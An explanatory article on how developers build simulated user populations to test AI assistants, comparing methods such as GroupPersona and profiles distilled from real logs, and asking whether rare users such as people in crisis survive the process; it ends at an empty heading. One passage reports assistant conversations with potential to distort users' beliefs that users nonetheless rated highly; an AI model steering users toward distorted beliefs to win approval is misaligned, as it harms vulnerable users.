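# Simulated user populations for testing AI assistants, and whether they keep rare behaviour

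## What simulated users are for, and why rare behaviour matters

A user simulator is a program that plays the user in a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers build simulators to test or train an assistant on far more conversations than they could arrange with people, and to do so before customers use it. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) dates the idea to the 1970s in information retrieval and to a few decades later in dialogue systems, with work by Eckert and colleagues in 1997. Older dialogue simulators mostly chose from a short list of actions, such as naming a price range or hanging up. Today the simulator is usually a large language model with written instructions about whom to imitate.

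Suppose a man asks an assistant to shorten a cover letter. The draft is still too long, so he writes only "half that". The second draft has the wrong job title. He corrects it, pastes in a sentence he had forgotten, and leaves without a thank-you. His conversation is logged with thousands of others. This log is the reference corpus, the real conversations that the developers want their simulated users to resemble. To imitate him, they write a profile, which many researchers call a "persona". They might write that he wants a cover letter cut to half a page, sends very short messages, reveals requirements one at a time, and corrects errors bluntly. A language model receives the profile, reads the new assistant's replies, and writes the user's side until it signals that it has finished. The simulated population is all the simulated users in a test, together with the share of each kind.

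Real experiments often use less detailed profiles than this. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used samples of 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million real exchanges with chatbots. They gave each simulator only a description of what the user had wanted and let it talk to one fixed assistant. In that set-up, the simulated man would be blunt only if the simulator happened to write that way.

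### Rare users and rare moments

The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of users, or of conversations, that show it. Some developers, such as Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Individual Personas*, draw simulated users from each behavioural group in proportion to its prevalence in the reference corpus. Tail behaviour has low prevalence, roughly one conversation in a thousand or fewer, though the exact cutoff is arbitrary.

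Companies have published a few estimates of how common safety-relevant behaviour is among their users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of acute distress in a given week. The numbers of people below are based on those percentages and assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month.

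| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some users more than once. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reached the same figure of 560,000 but described these users as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The estimate doesn't show this, because OpenAI counted users whose messages showed possible signs of mental health problems, whatever their reason for using the chatbot.

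The percentages are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. For example, if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.07% of all users. Only about one in fifteen of those flagged would actually show the signs.

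Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, counting conversations rather than users. They used a tool that shields the raw text from the researchers. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that it could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. About one in 300 showed evidence of severe vulnerability in the user. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 such conversations daily. The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships than in technical ones, so the same behaviour would look even rarer in a reference corpus of programming sessions.

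A prevalence of one in a thousand can arise in two ways. The behaviour may come from a rare kind of user, such as the people Sharma and colleagues describe who address the assistant as "Master" and ask its permission for everyday decisions, in some cases across more than a hundred exchanges. Or it may come from a rare moment in an ordinary user's life, as when the man with the cover letter loses his job and writes one night that he sees no reason to go on. Sharma and colleagues also note that one person can at different times be a prisoner, a millionaire or a patient with a life-threatening diagnosis.

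A rare kind of user needs its own profile, with a small share of the simulated population. A rare moment, such as a crisis, can happen to an ordinary user, possibly halfway through a request about a letter. A separate "person in crisis" profile misses part of what makes this situation hard, because the user still has an ordinary person's habits and history. The simulator therefore has to let a common kind of user change during a conversation.

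Weekly figures don't show whether the same people are affected each week or different ones. If the same 0.07% of people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If the affected people were drawn independently each week from a fixed set of users, about 3.6% of that set would show signs at some point in the year. The true yearly share is presumably somewhere between, but OpenAI's page doesn't give enough information to work it out. The message column gives a hint about how many of an affected user's messages show the signs in a given week. If affected users write as many messages as other people, the fraction is roughly one in seven (0.01% divided by 0.07%). If they write more, it is smaller.

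### What an average leaves out

A developer can estimate how good an assistant is on average with a simulated population that gets only the common kinds of user right, because rare users hardly affect the average. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an automated grader at OpenAI found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standard 27% of the time, and its successor 92%. Suppose those rates held for every user with signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.07% of weekly users, and nothing else changed. The average over all weekly users would rise by 0.65 × 0.07%, or less than 0.05 percentage points, which most dashboards would show as noise.

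The average can even be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-baseline rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, their term for distorted beliefs, judgments or actions. A test that scored assistants by the satisfaction of simulated users might therefore reward the behaviour that a safety team wants to remove, if the simulated users were realistic enough to reproduce this preference.

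Safety testing needs to find out whether a serious failure exists and how many people would encounter it. To look for failures, OpenAI uses live traffic and also conversations chosen because they are likely to provoke a bad reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates from these chosen conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". The August 2025 model fell short in 73% of the difficult conversations above, but multiplying that rate by 560,000 would not give the number of people harmed. Estimating that number requires knowing how common the rare behaviour is, and a simulated population is one way to find out, if it contains that behaviour.

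How large would the test have to be? A behaviour of prevalence p is absent from one randomly drawn conversation with probability 1 − p, and from n independent conversations with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.001, a test of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of containing the behaviour at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations, because the number needed is close to 3/p when p is small. At OpenAI's 0.07%, with one conversation per simulated user, it takes about 4,300.

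One encounter provides little evidence, though. If the assistant mishandles one in ten of these conversations, the failure has a prevalence of 0.0001, and testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing groups also takes many sessions. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, scores a group only if it has at least 30 real and 30 simulated sessions. If a group makes up one session in a thousand, reaching that threshold would take, on average, about 30,000 real and 30,000 simulated sessions.

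All of this assumes that the simulator produces the behaviour at its real rate. If some step in building the population has reduced p to zero, increasing n will not make the behaviour appear.

### Measuring the distance between two populations

Researchers usually judge a whole population by sorting conversations into categories of behaviour and comparing the shares. Write P(c) for the share of real conversations in category c and Q(c) for the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

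KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)],

where the sum runs over all categories. In words: for each category, take the logarithm of how many times more common it is in reality than in the simulation, and average these logarithms with the real shares as weights. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It is not symmetric. Mehri and colleagues make use of this. They read a high KL(P ‖ Q) as low recall, meaning that the simulator fails to show things that real users do, and a high KL(Q ‖ P) as low precision, meaning that it shows things that real users don't.

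The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

It is zero for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Suppose 10% of real users correct the assistant bluntly, like the man with the letter, but only 1% of simulated users do. Then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01), which is 0.144, while KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.071 and the JS divergence is 0.022. If the simulator produces no blunt users at all, KL(P ‖ Q) becomes infinite because the formula divides by zero, whereas JS rises only to 0.036. Researchers avoid the infinity by adding a small amount to every category before they compute KL, as Mehri and colleagues did, but this also means that a missing category raises KL less. Each logarithm is weighted by its category's share,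 so the same ratio between real and simulated shares counts a hundred times less in a category that is a hundred times rarer.

### The generic user

For a long time, simulated users were meant to behave like typical users. Developers of spoken dialogue systems wanted to train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), which takes more dialogues than any recorded corpus contains. A simulator trained on a corpus could generate as many as they liked. As late as 2018, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* said that its simulator learns from recorded examples "since the aim is for it to learn typical user behaviour".

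To get more variety than that, Rieser and Lemon (2006), in *Cluster-based user simulations for learning dialogue strategies*, built simulations from clusters for systems that must decide how to ask a user for clarification. Their simulations' average error was 53% lower than that of a model that always takes the most likely action, and 34% lower than that of one that chooses at random. *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (Rieser and Lemon, 2011) gives a fuller account, in which the clusters group situations rather than people. An algorithm sorted the system's acts into three classes, for example putting an explicit request for confirmation together with a rejection. The simulated user then responded to each act with the frequencies that real users had shown across its whole class. With little data, this let the simulator produce reactions that the corpus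 happened not to contain for one particular act.

The same account compares four models by their KL divergence from the data. A model that smoothed the raw frequencies came closest, at 0.087, followed by the cluster-based one at 0.095. Random choice scored 0.43, and the model that always played the most frequent action was worst, at 0.48. The two authors trained their system on the cluster-based simulator because it explored more, and tested it on the smoothed one because it was more realistic.

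Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2012) raised a more basic objection in *Clustering Behaviors Of Spoken Dialogue Systems Users*. A corpus combines dialogues from many people who behave differently. An experienced caller gives all the details at once to get through quickly, for example, while a newcomer waits for each question. They wrote that a simulator learned from the combined dialogues can only reproduce "some generic user behavior, perhaps not representative of any user". Their remedy was to sort the dialogues by kind of user first. They turned each dialogue, whatever its length, into one vector by adding up the features of its successive states, giving later states less weight. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points.

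The method split 3,000 artificial dialogues, 1,544 from a scripted expert and 1,456 from a scripted novice, into groups of 1,549 and 1,451 whose actions matched the two scripts well. It split 480 dialogues between people and a restaurant-information system into four groups, of 35, 124, 114 and 207. The KL divergence between the actions of the first group and those of each other group was about 2 or more. But even the smallest group held 7% of the dialogues, and by the formula above, a behaviour of prevalence 0.001 has only a 38% chance of appearing at all among 480. Chandramohan and colleagues also noted that k-means has trouble with groups that contain little data. The average cosine similarity between a dialogue and its group's centre (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, compared with 0.4 for the undivided corpus. A group's centre therefore represented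 its members better than the generic user had, but still only roughly.

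## Sorting logged conversations into behavioural groups

In 2012, researchers who wanted to group users by behaviour had to compute vectors of dialogue features. A language model can now read every conversation in a log and describe the user's behaviour in words. Liu and colleagues at Amazon used such descriptions to build GroupPersona (June 2026), a method that sorts the reference corpus into behavioural groups and writes a profile for each one. They published their thresholds and prompts, so readers can follow the man with the cover letter through every step.

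### From a conversation to a signature

Suppose he attached the letter as a file, so his four messages have only 5, 2, 6 and 18 words. A language model reads the conversation and picks one label for each of twelve dimensions. The last column shows the labels he would plausibly get.

| Dimension | Permitted labels | The man with the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main intent | task, information-seeking, chitchat, music, reminder, alarm, smart home | task |
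| Interaction mode | command, question and answer, multi-turn dialogue | command |
| User type | power user, one-shot user, tasker, casual | tasker |
| Message length (median) | short (up to 6 words), medium (7–20), long (21 or more) | short |
| Goal | tasker, explorer, goal-switcher, chatter | tasker |
| Persistence after a bad reply | high, medium, low | medium |
| Topic cohesion | high, medium, fragmented | high |
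| Politeness | direct, polite, formal, friendly | direct |
| Flexibility | adaptive, static | adaptive |
| Adapts tone to the assistant | high, low | low |
| Repair after a breakdown | rephrase, clarify, ignore, retry | clarify |
| Reaction to errors | ask for clarification, repeat, restart, abandon | unknown |

Two of these labels are hard to assign. His messages are orders, which fits "command", but they also build on one another over several turns, which fits "multi-turn dialogue". The prompt's rule for ties is to take the label that comes first in the list. The last dimension has no label for a user who only points out the mistake, so the model has to answer "unknown" or choose a label that doesn't fit. The later steps all depend on this list, so if two users differ only in something it leaves out, such as despair, GroupPersona treats them as identical.

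Grouping conversations by identical labels would leave a great many groups with a single member, because the table allows about 2.3 million combinations and each corpus had 1,000 training conversations.

Some labels also add little to the others. People who give commands in order to finish one task usually write short messages, so a method that compares users on all three labels partly counts the same habit twice. GroupPersona looks for such dependencies with association rules, a technique from the analysis of shopping baskets. A rule A ⇒ b predicts one label, b, from a set A of one to three other labels. Three numbers describe how good the rule is:

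support = share of all conversations that contain both A and b

confidence = support / share of all conversations that contain A

lift = confidence / share of all conversations that contain b

A lift of 1 means that knowing A doesn't help to predict b. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 conversations have short messages, that 100 have both the "command" label and the "tasker" goal, and that 90 of those 100 have short messages. The rule from "command" and "tasker" to "short" then has a support of 0.09, a confidence of 0.90 and a lift of 2. Liu and colleagues keep rules with a support of at least 0.03, a confidence of at least 0.80 and a lift of at least 1.3. They rank them by

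score = confidence · log₂(lift) · √support,

which is 0.27 in this example. Then they shorten the rules: if GroupPersona can drop a label from A and lose no more than 0.05 in confidence, it does so.

A strong correlation can be an accident of how the corpus was built, so Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, judges every shortened rule. It receives the rule, its statistics and three matching conversations. It has to reject the rule if, for instance, both sides mean the same thing or the corpus's construction forces the connection. Liu and colleagues give the rule about short messages as one that should pass, and a rule from short messages to fragmented topics as one that should fail if it only reflects how the corpus was built. The four corpora produced between 88 and 142 candidate rules each, and the model accepted 54% to 67% of them. Annotators from the project rated its verdicts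 3.83 out of 5 on average. They agreed only moderately on such judgments, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An accepted rule deletes the predicted label from every conversation that contains the whole rule. If P is the set of a conversation's twelve labels, its reduced signature is

R = P \ {b ∈ P : some accepted rule A ⇒ b has A ⊆ P}.

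For the man with the letter, the rules delete "short" and keep the other eleven labels. This is typical, since they deleted only 1.07 to 1.67 labels per conversation on average. Liu and colleagues call the remaining labels the "core behavioral signature", but these make up most of the original description.

### From signatures to simulated users

To form a group, GroupPersona takes the most common signature among the conversations that don't yet have a group. This signature, S, is the seed. Every remaining conversation joins if its own signature R is similar enough:

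J(R, S) = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S| ≥ 0.50.

J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of labels the two signatures share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. GroupPersona then removes the group from the pool and repeats the process with the most common remaining signature until every conversation has a group.

Suppose the first seed resembles the man's signature except that its users are polite rather than direct, rephrase requests rather than clarify them, and repeat themselves after an error. The two signatures share eight of their fourteen distinct labels, so J is 0.57 and he joins its group. With a fourth difference, J would be 7/15, or 0.47, and he would stay in the pool. Members can differ from their seed on about a quarter of the labels, and from each other on more. The procedure is also greedy, meaning that it never revises an assignment, so he stays in this group even if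 a later seed matches him on ten labels out of eleven.

Each group then gets up to four root labels, which serve as its name. A root must occur in at least 60% of the group's signatures and be at least 1.15 times as common there as in the whole training corpus. "Command" might qualify in the man's group, but "direct" won't if most of the members are polite. A group also needs at least three conversations and at least one root. Otherwise GroupPersona merges it into the nearest valid group, so a kind of user with only one or two logged conversations never gets a profile. Liu and colleagues chose these thresholds by comparing eight settings on 200 held-out training conversations. The chosen setting produced 73 to 104 groups per corpus, or roughly 10 to 14 conversations per group, and residual rates (their measure of what fails the two requirements) of 7.5% to 10.2%.

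A language model writes the profile after reading up to 30 of the group's conversations. It turns the roots into a short description of the user and adds a few tendencies, which are common habits outside the roots. Tendencies can include labels that the rules deleted earlier. One group of 53 casual chatters had "chitchat" and "casual" among its roots, and 81% of its members wrote long messages, so the profile could list long messages as a tendency. The prompt instructs the model to leave out any behaviour that appears in fewer than a third of the conversations it has read. The profile also gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of turns and of message length.

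The last step is prevalence-weighted sampling. If a group has n of the N training conversations, GroupPersona picks it with probability n/N for each simulated user. With 1,000 training conversations and 500 simulated users, the group of 53 chatters would be picked about 27 times, and a group of five would be picked two or three times. The simulator receives the group's profile and the opening of a real conversation, which it continues as the user. The assistant sees only the conversation. The man with the letter adds one-thousandth to his group's share, but the simulated users drawn from that group will probably say please, unlike him.

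### Believable users in the wrong proportions

Most earlier methods give each simulated user a separate profile and, if they include any check, test whether the conversation fits that profile. This can't show whether the simulated population has the right mix of behaviours, which requires counting how many users show each one. Suppose that 30 of 100 real users give up after one bad reply, while a simulator produces 100 patient users. Every transcript is believable, because many real people are patient, and every simulated user may fit its profile exactly, but the simulator has left out the users who give up.

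Liu and colleagues count by computing the JS divergence for each of the twelve dimensions and taking the mean:

behavioural JS = (1/12) · Σ JS(p_d, q_d),

where p_d is the distribution of labels on dimension d among the reference conversations and q_d the distribution among the simulated ones. They compare each dimension separately, so the score does not depend on which labels occur together in one user.

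The GroupPersona experiments used four corpora, each with 1,000 training conversations and 500 test conversations. Two, called Public, combine MultiWOZ, which contains dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant, with Wizard of Wikipedia, in which people chat about encyclopaedia topics. The other two come from Reddit threads in forums such as AskReddit and relationship_advice. Each pair has a Basic version, which is meant to stay close to the source, and an Advanced version, in which a language model rewrote the conversations with more varied wording. GroupPersona and seven baselines continued the same openings from the test conversations. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 generated and labelled all the conversations.

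FaithfulPersona had the lowest average among the baselines. It writes a short profile to suit each opening and uses a verifier to discard profiles that don't fit. The table compares it with GroupPersona and with two versions of GroupPersona that used other groups. The last row gives the divergence between two samples of the same reference corpus, which is above zero because of chance variation.

| Behavioural JS (lower is closer) | Public-Basic | Public-Advanced | Reddit-Basic | Reddit-Advanced | Average |
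| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GroupPersona | 0.148 | 0.228 | 0.156 | 0.174 | 0.177 |
| GroupPersona with k-means groups | 0.182 | 0.248 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| FaithfulPersona | 0.235 | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.280 | 0.234 |
| GroupPersona with random groups | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Two reference samples | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

GroupPersona's average is 24.4% below FaithfulPersona's, though the two tie on Reddit-Basic. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on one model's labels. When DeepSeek-R1 or Llama-3 relabelled the same conversations, GroupPersona still beat ConceptPersona, another strong baseline, by more than 20%. It also came closest on two older schemes for classifying what speakers do in a dialogue (such as asking, thanking or apologising), neither of which was used to form the groups.

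Still, if 0.026 is the best possible score, GroupPersona closed only about 27% of the gap that FaithfulPersona had left. Liu and colleagues also found a divergence of 0.15 to 0.16 between the Public corpus, in which people discuss restaurants and encyclopaedia topics, and the Reddit corpus. On average, GroupPersona's simulated users diverged more than that from the users they were meant to resemble.

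The comparison with the baselines was also uneven. One baseline received four training conversations as examples, and another drew its topics in the training proportions, but none had the group profiles or the prevalence of each group, which GroupPersona took from the training data. It is not very surprising that a method with these statistics matches the population better than methods without them. The obvious control would be to give a simulator the overall statistics of the corpus in a single profile, with no groups. Liu and colleagues say they did not test this.

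The random groups come close to that control. A random handful of conversations looks much like the whole corpus, so its profile is fairly generic. With such profiles the average rose to 0.245, slightly worse than FaithfulPersona, which is decent evidence that the statistics help only if the groups are real. But the grouping need not be elaborate, since ordinary k-means groups gave 0.207, nearly half of the full method's improvement over FaithfulPersona. The full method without the language model's check on the rules gave 0.189.

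Liu and colleagues also report a structural score, which compares features such as the number of turns. In all four corpora, this score is identical to three decimals for the full method, the version without the rule check, the k-means version and the random version. Four separately generated sets of conversations would hardly ever agree that exactly, so these results call for some caution.

Other ablations (tests that remove one component) kept the groups but removed part of the simulator's prompt. The average rose to 0.186 without the tendencies, 0.200 without the real opening, 0.218 without the description of the roots, and 0.243 without the statistics on turns and message length. So telling the simulator how much to write mattered more than telling it what kind of person to be. This may be partly because some of the twelve labels are defined by length. "Short" is a word count, and "multi-turn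 dialogue" requires at least three exchanges.

### When a higher quality score means less realism

Developers often ask a language model to rate simulated conversations for quality, but a higher rating does not necessarily mean a better simulation. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate conversations from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including flow, consistency and usefulness. The reference conversations averaged 6.92, while DiaSynth, a baseline that builds conversations from topics, averaged 8.69 and three other baselines scored above 8.

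People hesitate, change the subject, make false starts and drop out. Conversations from a simulator that does none of this are smoother and less realistic, and they get higher ratings for that reason. The judge's prompt included a warning about this, defined a high rating as a close match to the reference corpus, and provided three reference conversations for comparison. The judge still rated the output of four baselines as more typical of the corpus than real conversations from the corpus.

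For this reason Liu and colleagues scored each method by its average absolute difference from the reference ratings across the eight dimensions. GroupPersona had the smallest difference, 0.63, followed by 0.91 for the baseline that only showed the simulator four training conversations. On average, GroupPersona scored above the reference conversations, so its users were still slightly too polished, while the baseline scored below them.

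### Whose behaviour the groups describe

None of the four corpora comes from the logs of a deployed assistant. The people in MultiWOZ were playing roles, and the people on Reddit were talking to each other. The labels for alarms, music and smart homes suit a voice assistant, and the prompt tells the simulator it is talking to one. Users of such a product may behave quite differently from the people in MultiWOZ or on Reddit.

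It is unclear how much of the reference text people wrote. Liu and colleagues describe the Basic corpora as lightly standardised source dialogues, but a prompt in their appendix tells a language model to extract the facts of each source conversation and write a new one, in which the Basic user is brief, direct and never courteous. The group of 53 chatters comes from Public-Basic, yet its members mostly wrote long messages and were often polite or formal, so perhaps the model did not follow this prompt or the researchers did not use it there. A language model did rewrite the two Advanced corpora, so on these GroupPersona's score measures how closely a model's simulated users resemble users whose messages were also written by a model.

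The study also doesn't measure safety failures. It used a fixed, generic assistant meant to keep the conversation going, and didn't test whether a better-matched population would find more of the assistant's mistakes. None of the twelve dimensions covers whether a user is in distress, deluded or trying to cause harm. With 1,000 training conversations, a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent before the sorting begins.

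### What companies disclose about their own logs

Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, gives the most detailed account of grouping real production data. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated shoppers that browse two versions of a shop to predict which will sell more. The logs are clickstreams (records of page views, searches and purchases), not conversations with an assistant, but the steps are similar. K-means sorts the shopping sessions into five groups by features such as duration, number of products viewed and order value. Castelo and colleagues chose five by weighing how tight and balanced the groups were and whether people could make sense of them.

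They then set the number of simulated shoppers in each group who intend to buy:

buyers = clip(round(a · n), 1, n − 1).

Here n is the number of simulated shoppers in the group, a is the rate at which its real members put something in the basket, and "clip" keeps the result between 1 and n − 1, so every group contains at least one buyer and one browser. This rule can distort the proportions considerably. If one in a thousand real members puts something in the basket and the group has 100 simulated shoppers, rounding would give zero buyers, but the rule raises this to one, which is ten times the real rate. For the profiles, however, Castelo and colleagues use the n sessions closest to the centre of the group, because they want the most representative ones.

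Unlike Liu and colleagues, they checked the simulated population against a real outcome. In 20 shops that had changed their design, the simulated shoppers' basket rate moved in the same direction as the real one 69% of the time, and the sizes of the simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.64. Replacing the profiles from the shop's own traffic with profiles from similar shops gave 62% and 0.27, and using no profiles gave 52% and 0.27. This suggests that a shop's own data are worth using, but the sample is small enough that coin flips would get at least 14 of the 20 directions right about 6% of the time.

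The bank Nubank tests its customer-support agents with Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snowglobe can extract use cases, linguistic styles and the distribution of both from past conversations, then spread simulated conversations across the combinations. The paper doesn't disclose how Snowglobe sorts the conversations or how many categories it finds.

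They do publish a comparison of 1,000 simulated conversations with 4,000 real ones about card delivery. The median real customer wrote 19 words in the whole conversation, and the median simulated customer wrote 111. Only 0.1% of real customers wrote 200 words or more, compared with 14.9% of simulated ones. Grouping by topic and style evidently did not stop the simulated customers from writing much more than real ones.

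The simulation was still of some use for comparing agents. Alcobaça and colleagues ranked four versions of the agent by failure rate, and the simulated conversations put five of the six pairs in the same order as the real conversations did. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. The ranking also uses average failure rates, which rare customers affect little.

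Cresta, which sells software for contact centres, launched a product that derives profiles from a client's conversations and ranks them by their share of the traffic. *Introducing Synthetic Customers*, Cresta's announcement, gives the example of 12 profiles that represent about 82% of conversation volume, and calls such a figure "defensible and actionable". Each profile links to the conversations behind it, so a client can inspect them. But Cresta doesn't explain how it forms the groups or how similar a conversation must be to a profile to count as represented. Without this, the percentage has little meaning, because with a loose enough criterion one profile could represent everybody. In another of Cresta's examples, four profiles cover 100% of a company's account-support traffic. Even if the 82% is accurate, most of the rare customers would be in the other 18%. Cresta says that it tests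 whether people and AI can tell its simulated conversations from real ones, but the announcement contains no results.

Some developers set the proportions without counting real users. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a test of how assistants cope when users change their goals, has five invented user types. It gives the largest share of its tasks to a moderately experienced user, on the grounds that such users are the most common in business support. Other developers don't form groups. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, turns each support transcript it selects into exactly one test scenario, so that engineers can trace every simulated conversation back to a real case.

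## Modelling users one at a time

GroupPersona would simulate the man with the cover letter as polite, because most people in his group are. A developer can avoid this by modelling each user separately. But researchers use the word "persona" for at least four designs, which differ in how much information about the real user the simulator receives.

| Design | What goes in | What the simulator receives | How developers assemble a population |
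| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented profile | The developers' ideas about users | A written description | Draw descriptions at frequencies they choose or measure |
| Distilled profile | One real user's conversations | A written summary, sometimes with quotations | Use one profile per real user, sometimes with added variants |
| Trained user model | Messages from a great many users | The user's goal and the conversation so far | Run the same model on many goals |
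| Learned vector | Many sessions, each turned into a list of numbers | Instructions and examples derived from one vector | Take the vectors of real sessions or generate new ones |

An invented profile can describe any user, including one who has never appeared in a log. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding assistants, combines two ways of reporting a problem (clearly or vaguely) with four attitudes to its cause, such as offering a correct guess with little confidence. The researchers wrote these descriptions themselves and used real sessions to set how common each one is, including 13,530 sessions for the opening messages. This method leaves out any kind of user the researchers did not think of, even if that kind appears in the logs.

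Language models also tend to overact. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions such as "you are an angry customer" led simulators to add stage directions like "sniffling", and that different models acted out the same instruction very differently. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, contains many such instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed them, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on retail tasks but hardly changed on airline tasks.

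### Profiles distilled from one person's history

Zhu and colleagues built their own profiles from WildChat, which they filtered down to 21,637 English conversations by 7,311 people, about three per person. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands for a simulator, with examples from that person's messages. One command is to request more options when unsatisfied, with the example "share 10 more". For the man with the letter, a command might be to ask for changes in two or three words, with the example "half that". The 7,275 profiles also include details such as age and occupation, which the method infers if the user never stated them.

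To test the profiles, they simulated 600 of the conversations again and had GPT-4o judge whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. The average match rate was 24.2% when the simulator was given only the task, and 45.3% when it was also given the profile. Technical knowledge raised both averages because it matched 93% of the time with or without the profile. On the other four dimensions, which cover temperament, writing style, ways of giving information and pacing, the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. Writing style remained the hardest to match, at 26.2%.

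Even these rates are probably higher than they would be for a new conversation, because in 530 of the 600 cases the profile drew at least partly on the conversation that the simulator had to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues deleted the quotations from that conversation but kept the commands.

They also gave randomly chosen profiles to the simulated customers in τ-bench. Averaged over six simulator models, the agent's success rate was 3.2 points lower on airline tasks and 3.5 points lower on retail tasks than with customers who had no profile. But it rose in three of the twelve comparisons, once by 7.3 points, so the effect depends a lot on which model plays the customer.

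Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) followed their comparison of real and simulated WildChat users with *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, which needs only one conversation to build each user's profile. The profiles are text, with one part for the task and one for the user's behaviour. To improve the model that writes them, a simulator acts out each profile, and a judge compares the result with the real conversation and identifies what the profile missed. The model rewrites the profile and is then trained to produce the improved version on its first attempt.

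On 700 conversations, profiles from the trained model, UserRepGen-4B, scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, compared with 3.41 for the same model before training and 3.90 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Training made the profiles more concrete, with fewer phrases like "goal-oriented" and more observable habits, including things the user does not do, such as stating every requirement at the start.

The simulated population also came closer to the real one. The JS divergence fell from 0.389 when the simulator had only a task description from the untrained model, to 0.315 when it also had that model's description of behaviour, and to 0.273 with both descriptions from UserRepGen-4B. These numbers can't be compared with GroupPersona's, because Mehri and colleagues sorted the 700 conversations into 500 categories. With so few conversations per category, chance alone produces a sizeable divergence.

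### From 189 programmers to 1,000 profiles

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, show how to turn individual profiles into a population. They wanted simulated users for training coding assistants, not testing safety, but the steps would be the same.

They started from SWE-Chat, a corpus of sessions between programmers and coding assistants in which each session has a user identifier. For each programmer, they computed medians and rates over all sessions, such as the number of words per message and the share of messages that correct the assistant. From these they derived a level of expertise and settings for vagueness, pushback, changes of requirements, verbosity and how early the user reveals requirements. They gave these measurements to a language model, Kimi-K2.6, with a few opening messages and corrections as samples of tone. The model wrote a short profile without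 project-specific details, and a second pass checked the profile against the measurements. One profile describes an expert who opens with a detailed request, then becomes terse, and objects to roughly a quarter of the assistant's replies.

This gave 189 profiles, too few for their purpose, so Li and colleagues generated more by adapting MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into niches and looks for good ones in each. Here a niche is a combination of expertise, vagueness, pushback, changes of requirements and verbosity, with each numerical setting divided into three ranges. They kept only the niches that contained at least one real programmer. If SWE-Chat had no vague expert who constantly changed the requirements, the simulated population has none either.

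Each niche then received a target number of profiles, based mainly on how many real programmers it held, with a minimum that kept rare niches in the population. To reach the targets, the language model wrote variants that kept a real profile's settings and tone but changed details such as the programmer's job or preferred tools. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and variants that were unusually far from every real profile. The final population has 1,000 profiles, 189 from real users and 811 variants.

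The minimum is a form of oversampling, and it should help keep a rare kind of programmer in the simulated population if the data includes one. But the variants add very little new behaviour. If a niche has one real member, its other profiles are that person's habits with different job titles. A kind of programmer with a prevalence of one in a thousand has an 83% chance of being absent from 189 users, and if it is absent, the rule about niches excludes it from the simulated population.

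Li and colleagues trained a small model on conversations with these simulated users, and it averaged 34.0 across three coding benchmarks. The average was 32.0 when they both removed the profiles and went back to unoptimised shared instructions for the simulated users, so the profiles may account for only part of the difference. The optimised instructions tell every user to accept about 55% of the assistant's work without objection, which may make unusual users behave more like typical ones.

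### One model trained on everybody

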